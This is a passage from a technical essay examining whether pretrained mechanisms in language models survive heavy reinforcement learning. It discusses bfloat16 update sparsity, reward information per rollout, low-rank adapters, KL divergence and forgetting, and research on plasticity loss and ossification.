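For bfloat16 numbers, this is the same as requiring the two stored values to be identical. By this measure, RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, and SFT left 0.6% to 19% unchanged. RL still changed fewer stored weights than SFT, but it changed more than half of them in several models.

For individual models, the share of weights counted as unchanged depends heavily on the measure. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the fixed tolerance to two of the same models and found 77.4% of weights unchanged in DeepScaleR and 70.3% in DeepCoder. Zhu and colleagues found 53.8% and 45.5%.

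Zhu and colleagues also raised the learning rate, so that more updates would be large enough to survive rounding, and the sparsity largely disappeared. They cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the sparsity also mostly disappeared with 32-bit storage. The model's performance didn't improve in that work, so the extra changes that became visible apparently made little difference to what the model could do.

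Rounding probably accounts for much of the 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The learning rate was $3\times10^{-6}$, so over 10,400 steps in random directions, a weight would typically drift by about $3\times10^{-4}$. That is ten times the drift needed to change the bfloat16 value of a weight near 0.01. Many weights may have taken much smaller steps. But the 8-bit format in which DeepSeek-AI distributes the weights could by itself hide most of a drift this large, because its values are about 16 times as far apart as those of bfloat16.

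### The three gates

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding exaggerates a real pattern in the weight updates. They say three factors, which they call gates, determine which weights visibly change.

The first gate limits the size of each step. RL trains on the model's own responses, so a single update changes the output probabilities only slightly, even without an explicit KL penalty. Suppose an update changes the model's output distribution by a KL divergence of at most $K$, and that the distribution is sensitive to the weights by at least $\mu$ in every direction the update uses. Then for small $K$, the change to any weight matrix is approximately bounded by

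$$\|\Delta W\|_F\le\sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

where the left side is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The second gate is the structure the network acquired in pretraining. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple parts, each of which reads one input direction and writes one output direction with a certain strength. The directions of the strongest parts are called principal directions. Zhu and colleagues argue that changing these disturbs the model's behavior the most, so small RL updates go mainly into weaker directions. The third gate is rounding, which hides the smallest of these changes.

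As the theory predicts, RL barely rotated the principal directions or changed their strengths, while SFT changed both considerably. One comparison used two versions of Qwen3-14B with similar mathematics scores, so the difference isn't just that SFT had taught its model more. The pattern also held for models trained to search the web and fix software.

One training experiment updated only the half of the weights that contribute most to the principal directions, and the model moved away from its starting behavior more slowly than with any other selection tested. Updating the other half together with all the small weights, about 70% of the parameters in total, closely reproduced ordinary RL. This is probably the best evidence for the second gate, since it doesn't depend on counting which weights changed.

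Counting which weights changed gives weaker evidence. RL changed the principal weights less often than chance would predict, but these weights tend to be large, and large weights need larger updates to change in bfloat16. Five RL runs from the same model also changed many of the same weights. In one layer, the overlap was between 0.55 and 0.60, where 1 would mean identical sets, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 by chance. Rounding could help explain this too, because small weights change most easily and all five runs started with the same small weights.

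Before training, Zhu and colleagues also rotated some layers without changing the model's outputs, and the overlap in those layers fell to chance. They take this as causal evidence that the pretrained structure steers RL. But the rotation also changes which individual weights are small, so we would expect rounding to produce much the same result.

RL runs that update the same weights can still change them in different ways. Wu and colleagues compared the updates of separate RL runs layer by layer and found them nearly orthogonal, meaning that knowing the direction of one run's changes would barely help predict the other's. Averaging two RL-trained models lowered performance on GSM8K, while averaging two SFT models raised it. If RL simply strengthened the same few circuits every time, we would expect more agreement between runs.

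Even if the theory is right, it has limited bearing on heavy RL. The bound applies to one update at a time, and thousands of small updates can add up to a large one. No one has shown that the circuits researchers care about, such as those for addition or backtracking, lie mainly in the principal directions, so RL could preserve those directions and still rewrite a circuit that uses weaker ones.

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, explain sparsity in a related way. They measure how sensitive the model's own responses are to each weight, using a quantity called the Fisher information:

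$$F_i=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right],\qquad |g_i|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{Var}(R\mid x)\right]}\,\sqrt{F_i}$$

Here $g_i$ is the expected RL gradient for weight $i$, and the variance is the reward's variance across responses to the same prompt. So weights that barely affect the probabilities of the model's responses get small gradients on average, whatever the reward is.

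They used this to choose a few weights before training and froze the rest. On MATH-500, training 0.1% of Qwen3-1.7B-Base's weights recovered 85% of the improvement from training all of them, and training 5% recovered 99%. This is better evidence that mechanisms persist than sparsity in an ordinary run, because the frozen weights didn't change, even by amounts too small to survive rounding. Training at most about 1.7 million weights produced most of the gain, which leaves little room for rebuilding the whole network.

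But a restricted run shows only what a model can do by changing a few of its weights. A model free to change all of them may improve in a different way, and Zhang and colleagues note that other sparse subsets may also support learning. The set of most sensitive weights was fairly stable over their 1,000-step runs, with about 73% of the top 1% staying in that group.

### Longer runs change more weights

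If RL always left the same weights unchanged, sparsity should level off in long runs. Zhu and colleagues' comparison includes five models that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Two of them are the two versions of ProRL, which trained for thousands of steps.

| RL-trained model | Training data | Algorithm | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | mathematics | GRPO | 53.8% |
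| Archer-Code | programming | GRPO | 52.5% |
| DeepCoder | programming | GRPO | 45.5% |
| ProRL | mixed | GRPO | 38.4% |
| ProRL, second version | mixed | REINFORCE++ | 36.3% |

The longer runs left fewer weights unchanged, but they also differed from the shorter runs in other ways. The ProRL models trained on more kinds of problems, and the second version used a different algorithm. Learning rates may have differed too, and they directly affect how many weight changes survive rounding. The share of unchanged weights varies by 8.3 points among the three shorter runs, about as much as the 7.1-point gap between DeepCoder and the first ProRL model. Extrapolating from these five numbers to RL at the scale of pretraining would therefore be a mistake.

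Comparing checkpoints from a single run avoids most of these problems. Wu and colleagues tracked models of 1 and 4 billion parameters through training with PPO, an older RL algorithm, and found that sparsity gradually fell. Accuracy went up and down as it did, so changes to more weights didn't reliably come with better performance. In Mukherjee and colleagues' PRIME run, sparsity also fell but seemed to level off near 80%.

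*PRISM* (2026) measured both how many weights changed and by how much, from step 20 to step 960. Most of the total change occurred in the first 200 to 400 steps. The distance from the starting weights then leveled off, but the number of changed weights kept growing. A declining sparsity figure can therefore mean that many weights are crossing a rounding boundary through small changes, while the model barely moves farther from its starting point.

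Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that all their models might be severely undertrained and that sparsity might disappear with much more training. They think this is unlikely, partly because DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for more than 20 times as many steps as PRIME and still showed 86% sparsity. That comparison is weak evidence if 8-bit storage inflated the sparsity figure.

An estimate based on rounding alone suggests that sparsity would mostly disappear at parity. DeepSeek-R1-Zero would need roughly 2 million steps to reach parity. Over that many random steps at a constant learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, a typical weight would move by about $4\times10^{-3}$, or 70 times the spacing of bfloat16 values near 0.01. With batches 16 times as large, it would still move by about 17 times the spacing. Developers often lower the learning rate during long runs, which would reduce the drift. Even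 so, nearly every stored weight could change without any mechanism being replaced.

### Changed weights and changed mechanisms

Small weight changes can have a large effect if their effects add up instead of canceling. Suppose a neuron sums 4,096 weighted inputs, each either 1 or −1, and RL changes 573 of its weights (14%) by one bfloat16 step of $6.1\times10^{-5}$. If the changes have random signs, they typically shift the neuron's total by about $\sqrt{573}\times6.1\times10^{-5}\approx0.0015$. If every change has the same sign as its input, the shift is $573\times6.1\times10^{-5}\approx0.035$, which is 24 times as large. Similar shifts in many neurons could be enough to make a later circuit respond to a signal that previously had no effect on it, as in Ward and colleagues' backtracking experiment, even if most of the weights had not changed.

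The reverse also happens. An attention head uses one matrix, $W_V$, to read information and another, $W_O$, to write it, and only their product affects the output. For any rotation $R$,

$$(W_OR^{\top})(RW_V)=W_OW_V$$

because $R^{\top}R$ is the identity matrix. The rotation can change nearly every number in both matrices while the head computes exactly what it did before, apart from rounding errors. Zhu and colleagues' rotation experiment relied on this fact. Update sparsity for such a head would be close to zero, but its mechanism would be fully intact.

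The overall size of a weight change doesn't show how much it affects the model. Altaf added random noise to a model's weights, matched in size to a real post-training update, and GSM8K accuracy fell from 60% to 5%, far more damage than the real update did. The noise also barely changed the weights' effective rank, a measure of how evenly a matrix spreads its strength across directions. This is a reason to be cautious about Zhu and colleagues' spectral results too, since a matrix can keep nearly the same overall structure while the model stops working.

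Rank is no better a measure of how much the computation changed. Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL updates had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank, so they used almost every independent direction available. But pure noise scored 99.6% on a similar measure in Altaf's tests. Using a measure that gives more weight to the strongest directions, Altaf found that a supervised update was 4.5 times as concentrated as noise. Fine-tuning updates can therefore have a few strong directions and many weak ones. This would reconcile the nearly full rank of RL updates with the earlier finding that a rank-1 component accounts for most of their effect on reasoning.

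### How far sparsity should move an estimate

High sparsity is evidence for persistence only to the extent that it is more likely when mechanisms persist than when they don't. In runs of a few thousand steps, low learning rates and rounding would make high sparsity fairly likely either way. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that a circuit survived such a run, and that high sparsity is 1.25 times as likely if it survived as if it didn't. Finding high sparsity should then raise the reader's estimate to about 65%. The factor of 1.25 is a guess, but it's hard to justify a much larger one from stored weights alone.

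Zhang and colleagues' frozen-weight experiment justifies a somewhat larger shift in the estimate for short runs, because it shows that most of the improvement doesn't require changing most of the network. Neither result should shift the estimate much for RL at the scale of pretraining. If heavy training changed 95% of a model's stored weights, that would be weak evidence that the mechanisms had not survived, because slow drift across rounding boundaries could change just as many.

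## Whether compute measures how far a model can be changed

Compute, like the count of changed weights, may be a poor measure of how much RL changes a model. Two training stages can use the same amount of compute while one gives the network thousands of times as much information to learn from. If how much a network changes depends on that information, RL could match pretraining in compute and still change the model very little.

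### One bit per rollout

In pretraining, the text supplies the right answer at every token. In RLVR with a reward of 0 or 1, the checking program supplies one number for the whole rollout, however long it is. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, that number conveys on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The maximum is 1 bit, at a success rate of 50%. At 10% the reward conveys 0.47 bits, and at 1% only 0.08.

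The 1.1 billion rollouts that would bring DeepSeek-V3 to parity therefore convey at most 1.1 billion bits, or about 140 megabytes. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates that pretraining data usually contains around 1 bit of information per token, while Toby Ord, in an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates about 3. By these estimates, DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens supplied 15 to 44 trillion bits, 13,000 to 40,000 times as much as the rollouts would.

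These ratios overstate the difference, because the network can't have stored that much information from pretraining. Even 15 trillion bits would require each of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters to store about 22 bits, and Thinking Machines Lab cites work in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, pretraining left at most 1.3 trillion bits in the weights, which is still about 1,200 times the maximum from RL at parity.

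Ord warns that his figures are upper limits and that some bits are more useful than others. Whether a solution worked is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment rarely is. He guesses that RL's low information limits the breadth of what a model learns more than the depth. If so, RL on the scale of pretraining might rework the mechanisms for mathematics and programming and leave most others unchanged, and an average over the whole network would describe neither group well.

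Performance also rises slowly with RL compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord infers from OpenAI's charts that going from 20% to 80% on AIME takes about 10,000 times as much RL compute, whereas the same gain takes only 100 times as much compute if it is used for answering instead. He estimates that a gain the size of a full GPT generation would take about a million times as much RL compute, but this estimate combines several rough rules. Benchmark scores also don't measure how much a model has changed internally.

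### How small an update can be

If RL supplies so little information, a small update should be able to hold all of it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) tests this by freezing the network and adding the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix:

$$W'=W+\gamma BA$$

The rank is the number of columns in $B$. At rank 1, the added matrices for Llama-3.1-8B contain only 3 million trainable numbers.

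Thinking Machines Lab trained that base model with RL on GSM8K and MATH, trying many learning rates for each rank. Even rank 1 matched the best results of full training, within the noise. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, so its rewards conveyed at most 320,000 bits, about a tenth of the number of parameters in the rank-1 adapter. In larger runs with Qwen3-8B, models trained with adapters of different ranks improved almost identically to fully trained ones, and models trained either way learned to backtrack and check their work. In supervised training, however, low-rank adapters fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity. The lab predicts that LoRA could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose rewards conveyed at most 5.3 million bits.

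*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) shrank the update much further. Its method trains only a few numbers, which control how to recombine the strongest directions in each pretrained weight matrix. With 13 such numbers (26 bytes), RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while SFT raised it to 83%. But under a different setup in the same paper, the model scored 88.2% before this training, so much of the gain probably came from formatting or prompting.

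On six mathematics benchmarks, training just 196 parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced 87% of the average gain from full training. For Qwen2.5-7B-Math, training 196 parameters produced only 29% of the gain, and training about 100,000 produced 80%. Light RL can evidently get most of its benefit from a tiny adjustment to pretrained structure, but the size of that adjustment depends heavily on the starting model.

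The amount of reward information doesn't determine how much a run changes a model. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), GRPO with a rank-1 adapter brought Qwen3-8B to 79.3% on hard mathematics problems, while a rank-128 adapter trained with the same data and batch size ended at 4.7%. One bit of reward per rollout was apparently enough to ruin the model in the second run. However, these are single runs, and Thinking Machines Lab, which tuned the learning rate for each rank, reports no such collapse.

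### Small shifts in the output distribution

The KL divergence from the starting model measures change in behavior directly. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO without a KL penalty, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Across dozens of runs, the RL-trained models kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the SFT models lost more as they got better at the new task. The SFT solutions for mathematics came from DeepSeek-R1, so that part of the experiment compares RL with distillation from a much stronger model.

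The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL divergence, averaged over prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ is the trained one. Comparing predictors of forgetting took hundreds of runs, so the researchers used a toy problem. They pretrained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then trained it to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that each predictor explains.

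| Quantity | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL divergence | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL divergence | 0.93 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Activation change (L2) | 0.55 |
| Weight change (L1) | 0.34 |

In the language models, forward KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

RL forgot less because it trains on the model's own responses. In the toy problem, SFT on the correct labels closest to the starting model's own distribution forgot even less than RL did. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, for an idealized family of models, RL with a 0-or-1 reward converges to the perfect solution with the smallest reverse KL divergence from the starting model. For a single prompt, that divergence is the $\ln(1/p)$ derived earlier. Once the model has converged, a thousand times as many rollouts wouldn't increase it, so in this idealized case compute is almost no guide to how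 far the model has changed.

Real networks don't belong to that family, and the theorem doesn't cover the forward divergence, which predicted forgetting best. If a model goes from a 50% success rate to 99% only by reweighting its outputs, the reverse divergence is about 0.64 and the forward divergence about 1.61. At 99.99%, the reverse divergence is still below 0.7, but the forward divergence is 3.9. Measured by forward divergence, a long run can therefore keep moving a model even after it solves nearly every problem.

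Shenfeld and colleagues also ran the models on random Wikipedia paragraphs and compared which paragraphs had similar activations in each model. On a scale where 1 means full agreement with the starting model, the RL-trained model scored 0.94 and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. This is good evidence that light RL preserves representations of unrelated text, but it provides little evidence about the circuits that do the trained task.

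Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, dispute the general claim that RL resists forgetting. They trained vision-language models on five recent and varied tasks in sequence, and RL caused severe forgetting. A KL penalty on the current task didn't prevent it and made new tasks harder to learn. They argue that divergence on the current task predicts forgetting only when old and new tasks are similar, and prove a bound that uses divergence on the old task instead:

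$$|\Delta\,\text{expected reward}|\le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

$B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ the maximum response length, and $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ the average divergence per token. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and responses can be up to 1,000 tokens long, a divergence of only 0.0001 per token allows accuracy to fall by up to 22 points. So a small divergence per token is a weak guarantee for models that write long chains of reasoning.

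### What the one-bit limit leaves out

Thinking Machines Lab's derivation makes clear what the limit covers. The update from one rollout is the gradient of its log-probability multiplied by its advantage. Given the training so far, the gradient depends only on the text that the model wrote, so the advantage is the only part that reveals anything about which answers earn reward:

$$I(\text{update};\,\text{reward function}\mid\text{history})\le H(\text{advantage})$$

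The amount of information in a reward doesn't limit the size of the update or its effect on the network's computation. A random reward carries no information about the right answer but still changes the weights. Nanda and colleagues' network replaced its memorized solution while training on the same sums at every step, so the replacement required no new data. AlphaZero learned chess from games against itself, which is another reason to doubt that outside information limits what training can produce.

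A successful rollout can also teach more than one bit's worth of content. Tan, Du and Feng (2026, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*) trained the same small adapter with SFT and with GRPO on three-digit addition until both got about 95% right. SFT stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples, and GRPO stored about 57. They explain that when a model often samples the right answer, GRPO repeatedly reinforces the full answer. On another task, they planted secret codes that the model could learn only from the training answers. SFT stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes, while GRPO stored none. For a code that appeared 64 times in the data, GRPO sampled 1,536 answers, and at most ten matched. So the low information rate mainly restricts what RL can teach about responses that the model rarely produces.

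Tools bring in information from outside the model. Cursor describes a rollout in which Composer 2.5 had to rebuild a deleted feature, found a leftover type-checking cache, and worked out its format to recover a function signature. If the tests then pass, the reward is a single bit, but the update reinforces the whole procedure, including steps that depended on what the model found in the files.

Developers can also make the feedback more informative. A score for the fraction of 20 tests passed can convey up to 4.4 bits. Cursor's hints convey more because they give a target distribution over every possible token at the point of a mistake. A critic, a network that estimates the expected reward partway through a rollout, helps assign credit to particular tokens. But if it learns only from final rewards, it redistributes the information in them without adding any. Thinking Machines Lab itself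 says the one-bit claim may hold only for policy-gradient methods.

KL divergence can accumulate over long runs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that without a KL penalty, the objective doesn't refer to the base model. With a penalty whose reference model is regularly reset, each stretch of training stays close only to the previous stretch. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run had 26 stretches of 400 steps. If each had moved the model equally far, the total divergence would be about 676 times that of one stretch if they all went in the same direction, and about 26 times if their directions were unrelated.

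A small KL divergence from the base model can accompany a large change in which computation runs. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compared RL-trained versions of Olmo-3 and Qwen3 with their base models on identical text. The divergence was largest near the start of the response and fell sharply afterward. Making the base model begin with a suitable opening produced much of the gain from 300 steps of RL. If a base model chooses such an opening 1% of the time, always choosing it adds only 6.6 bits of divergence, yet the rest of the response may use different circuits. Those circuits were already in the base model, so this result supports the orchestration view. It also shows that KL divergence alone can't distinguish a change of wording from a change of method.

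### Which measure to use

Different measures can rank the same runs differently. The table compares two real runs with a hypothetical one that trains DeepSeek-V3 with as much reinforcement learning compute as its pretraining used. The hypothetical run's step count assumes R1-Zero's batch size, and its rollout count assumes 10,000-token responses.

| | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | ProRL, second version | DeepSeek-V3 at parity |
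|---|---|---|---|
| RL compute share | at most about 1.5% | about 4%, if pretraining used ten trillion tokens | 100% |
| RL steps | 10,400 | 3,000 | about 2 million |
| Rollouts | 5.3 million | 24.6 million | 1.1 billion |
| Parameters per rollout | 127,000 | 61 | 610 |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero took more steps than ProRL but had far fewer rollouts. ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter model has already received ten times as many rewards per parameter as DeepSeek-V3 would at parity. But if we count only the parameters that DeepSeek-V3 uses on each token, the parity run would have one rollout per 34 parameters, which is more than ProRL's model has received.

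Developers are more likely to disclose compute than any other measure, but longer rollouts raise it without adding rewards or updates. The number of training steps matters for slow processes such as weight decay, though the effect of those steps depends on the learning rate. The number of rollouts limits how much information the model can get from rewards, but it doesn't include what the model learns from tools. How far the weights move did poorly as a measure in Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison and in Altaf's test with random noise.

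KL divergence is the best-supported measure, but the evidence supports it as a predictor of forgetting, and whether a model forgets a skill doesn't show whether the circuit behind that skill survived. It also has to be reported with the set of prompts used and the unit, such as a token or a whole response. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) gives the divergence of a whole response as the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so it rises when responses get longer even if the change per token stays the same.

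No one has shown that any of these measures predicts whether a base model's circuits still perform the same functions after RL. Shenfeld and colleagues say that they lack a mechanistic account of why larger shifts disrupt earlier knowledge, and that the relationship is untested at frontier scale. In their language-model experiments, RL made only one pass over the training data. To find the right measure, researchers would need many checkpoints in which compute, steps, rollouts and KL divergence vary separately, and would need to causally test the same base-model circuits in each one.

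## Whether pretrained structure resists later rewriting

A base model's mechanisms might also survive heavy RL because pretraining made the network hard to change. Researchers have found that neural networks can lose the ability to learn after long training, and that pretrained networks sometimes end up worse than networks trained from scratch. If the same is true of large language models, RL could use as much compute as pretraining and still leave the old mechanisms in place because it couldn't build new ones. But most of this evidence comes from small networks or supervised training, and a recent study that varied both pretraining and RL found that more pretraining made RL work better.

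### How networks lose the ability to learn

Plasticity loss is a decline in a network's ability to learn new tasks after earlier training. It differs from forgetting, in which the network gets worse at old tasks. Earlier research had proposed four main causes, as Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) note in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*:

- Units become inactive. A unit that outputs almost nothing on any input contributes almost nothing to the answer. In many networks it also gets almost no gradient, so training can't revive it.
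- Weights grow. Many networks rescale a layer's output to a standard size, so doubling the layer's weights changes nothing in the output but makes an update of a given size half as effective.
- Features lose rank. Different units come to carry the same information, which gives later layers less to work with.
- The loss surface gets sharper. On a simple bowl-shaped surface with curvature $h$, gradient descent diverges if the learning rate is above $2/h$, so ten times the curvature requires steps a tenth as large.

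The best-known demonstration that networks can become worse at learning new tasks predates heavy RL on language models. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained image classifiers on a long series of tasks, each of which required telling two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The networks got up to 88% of test images right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear network or worse, although the tasks were no harder.

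They found the same problem in RL. A simulated ant learned to walk with PPO, and its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode, even though its environment had not changed. Most of the network's units had become inactive, the rank of its features had fallen, and its weights had kept growing. Penalizing large weights made the collapse less severe, and combining the penalty with reinitializing a few little-used units during training worked better. Nguyen and colleagues note that plasticity loss is especially pronounced in RL because the training data keep changing. But the ant's network started from random weights, so this experiment does not show whether pretraining protects a network from RL.

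Training too heavily on early data can also do lasting damage. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on them, and then resumed normal training. The robot hadn't recovered after almost a million new data points. In another run, a robot that trained too often on its data performed poorly, but a fresh network learned quickly from the same data, so the data were good enough and the failing network couldn't learn from them. Periodically resetting the networks while keeping the data raised the typical score on a set of control tasks from 501 to 656.

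Pretraining is a much better starting point than training on 100 data points thousands of times, because a base model sees trillions of varied tokens. Supervised fine-tuning for many passes over a small dataset is more similar to repeating those 100 data points.

### Plasticity in language models

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics solutions for either 2 or 32 passes over the data, then gave both versions the same GRPO training. RL raised the 2-pass version's average score from 9.1 to 17.0, but the 32-pass version's only from 10.0 to 14.9. The 32-pass version had larger gradients during RL, yet its weights moved less, possibly because its gradients pointed in different directions from step to step and mostly canceled out.

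The main problem may have been that the over-trained model had become extremely sure of each next token, with an entropy of 0.024 compared with 0.184 for the other version. Its rollouts for a given problem would be more alike, so more groups would have identical rewards and contribute nothing to training. That would slow RL even if the weights were as easy to change as before.

When Liu and colleagues averaged the over-trained weights with the base model's, RL brought the score to 17.0, the same as for the lightly fine-tuned version. Moving back toward the base weights shouldn't have helped if pretraining had made them rigid, so this result points to the extra SFT as the cause of the problem. The effect was less consistent in an 8-billion-parameter model trained to use tools. After RL, the over-trained version did worse than the moderately trained one on retail tasks (70.3 versus 78.3) but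 better on airline tasks (19.9 versus 16.1).

Prolonged next-token training can also make a language model worse at learning a new language. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its prediction error fell. More training on the other languages at first helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but models of every size eventually got worse at learning it. The changes were small, roughly a percent for the larger models. Three of the smaller models also declined when trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so the decline doesn't require abrupt changes of task.

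Larger models lasted longer before the decline began. The researchers fitted the relationship

$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters outside the embedding table and $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before learning starts to get worse. This gives about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion.

If we apply the formula to the 37 billion parameters that DeepSeek-V3 uses on each token, the decline would begin after about 36 trillion tokens. Pretraining plus RL at parity would total about 26 trillion, so the model would not reach that point. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the formula gives about 10 trillion tokens, and Meta pretrained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion. On this estimate, some small open models may have begun to decline before any RL. But DeepSeek-V3 is more than 100 times the size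 of the largest model used to derive the formula, and nobody knows whether a token of RL contributes as much to the decline as a token of pretraining.

None of the proposed causes explained the loss of plasticity on its own. The 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity, but its share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle. The weights of the 106-million-parameter model shrank for a while even as it got worse at learning. Researchers therefore can't yet tell from examining a base model whether it will resist RL.

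### When pretraining hurts later training

Ossification is a stronger claim than plasticity loss. It means that pretraining leaves a network less able to fit new data than a freshly initialized one. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, coined the term while comparing models trained on Python code from scratch with models pretrained on English text first. When Python data were scarce, pretraining helped a great deal:

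$$D_T=k\,D_F^{\,0.18}\,N^{0.38}$$

Here $D_F$ is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, $N$ is the number of parameters and $k$ is a constant. $D_T$ is how much more Python a model trained from scratch would need to do equally well. Since $D_T$ grows slowly with $D_F$, the relative benefit of pretraining shrinks as the amount of Python grows. With ten times as much Python, the ratio $D_T/D_F$ falls by a factor of about 6.6.

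Pretraining hurt small models that were fine-tuned on a lot of Python. The researchers estimated how much Python a model of a given size needs to get within about 1% of the performance it would reach with unlimited data. As the fine-tuning data approached that amount, the pretrained models fell behind those trained from scratch. The smallest pretrained models didn't catch up even with 10 or 100 times that amount. The researchers hadn't tuned their training settings for fine-tuning, though, and didn't investigate whether better settings would have fixed the problem. They say that large models might behave differently and that they don't know how far their findings apply to RL.

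RL at parity probably does not meet this condition and counts, for ossification, as fine-tuning on scarce data. Although DeepSeek-V3 would train on about 11 trillion rollout tokens after 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens, it would generate those rollouts itself, and the rewards would add at most 1.1 billion bits. That is far too little to train a comparable language model from scratch, and an untrained model would almost never earn a reward.

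Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining can make a model worse after instruction tuning. They took checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, and trained each to follow instructions. The base model improved throughout pretraining. But after instruction tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Its overall performance was about the same as that of a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

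The researchers traced the decline to what they call progressive sensitivity. They pretrained small models on different amounts of text and added the same amount of random noise to the weights of each. The more pretraining a model had, the more the noise hurt its text prediction, and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. They also analyzed a simple linear network that learns one feature at a time, strongest first. If $\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_n$ is the network's error with noise added after it has learned $n$ features, then

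$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_n-\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_{n-1}\ge(2d\gamma^2-\sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

where $\sigma_n$ is the strength of the newest feature, $\gamma$ the size of the noise and $d$ the width of the network. Learning the feature removes $\sigma_n^2$ of error, but it also gives the noise another way to do damage, worth $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$. Once the remaining features are weaker than $2d\gamma^2$, more pretraining makes the noisy network worse.

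In these experiments, long pretraining mainly made old skills easier to lose and didn't necessarily stop models from learning new ones. When the researchers trained OLMo-1B to handle images, for instance, checkpoints with more pretraining did better on the image task but lost more of their other abilities.

Springer and colleagues left RL to future work. They found that smaller weight changes delay the decline, and RL usually changes weights less than SFT does. Unlike random noise, RL's updates also mostly avoid the principal directions of the weight matrices. Both are reasons to expect less damage per step than in their experiments, but an RL run at parity with pretraining would take many more steps.

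### Chess models that learn faster after more pretraining

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026) found that models with more pretraining gained more from the same RL, the opposite of what we would expect if pretraining made models harder to change. The researchers pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, with a vocabulary of 81 tokens. They then used SFT to teach the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. After that, they ran GRPO on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was correct.

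They ran RL on models of four sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters, each with 8 to 11 different amounts of pretraining. For each run, they fitted the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt to

$$R(C)=R_{\mathrm{ref}}+B\log_{10}\frac{C}{C_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

where $C$ is RL compute, $R_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the score at a reference amount $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $B$ is the gain from each tenfold increase. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at the smallest reference amount and 0.99 at the largest. The gain $B$ also increased with the logarithm of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84. The researchers found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, using 14 checkpoints with 10 to 200 billion tokens of pretraining. It also fits Bansal and colleagues' finding that RL was unreliable on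 very early checkpoints.

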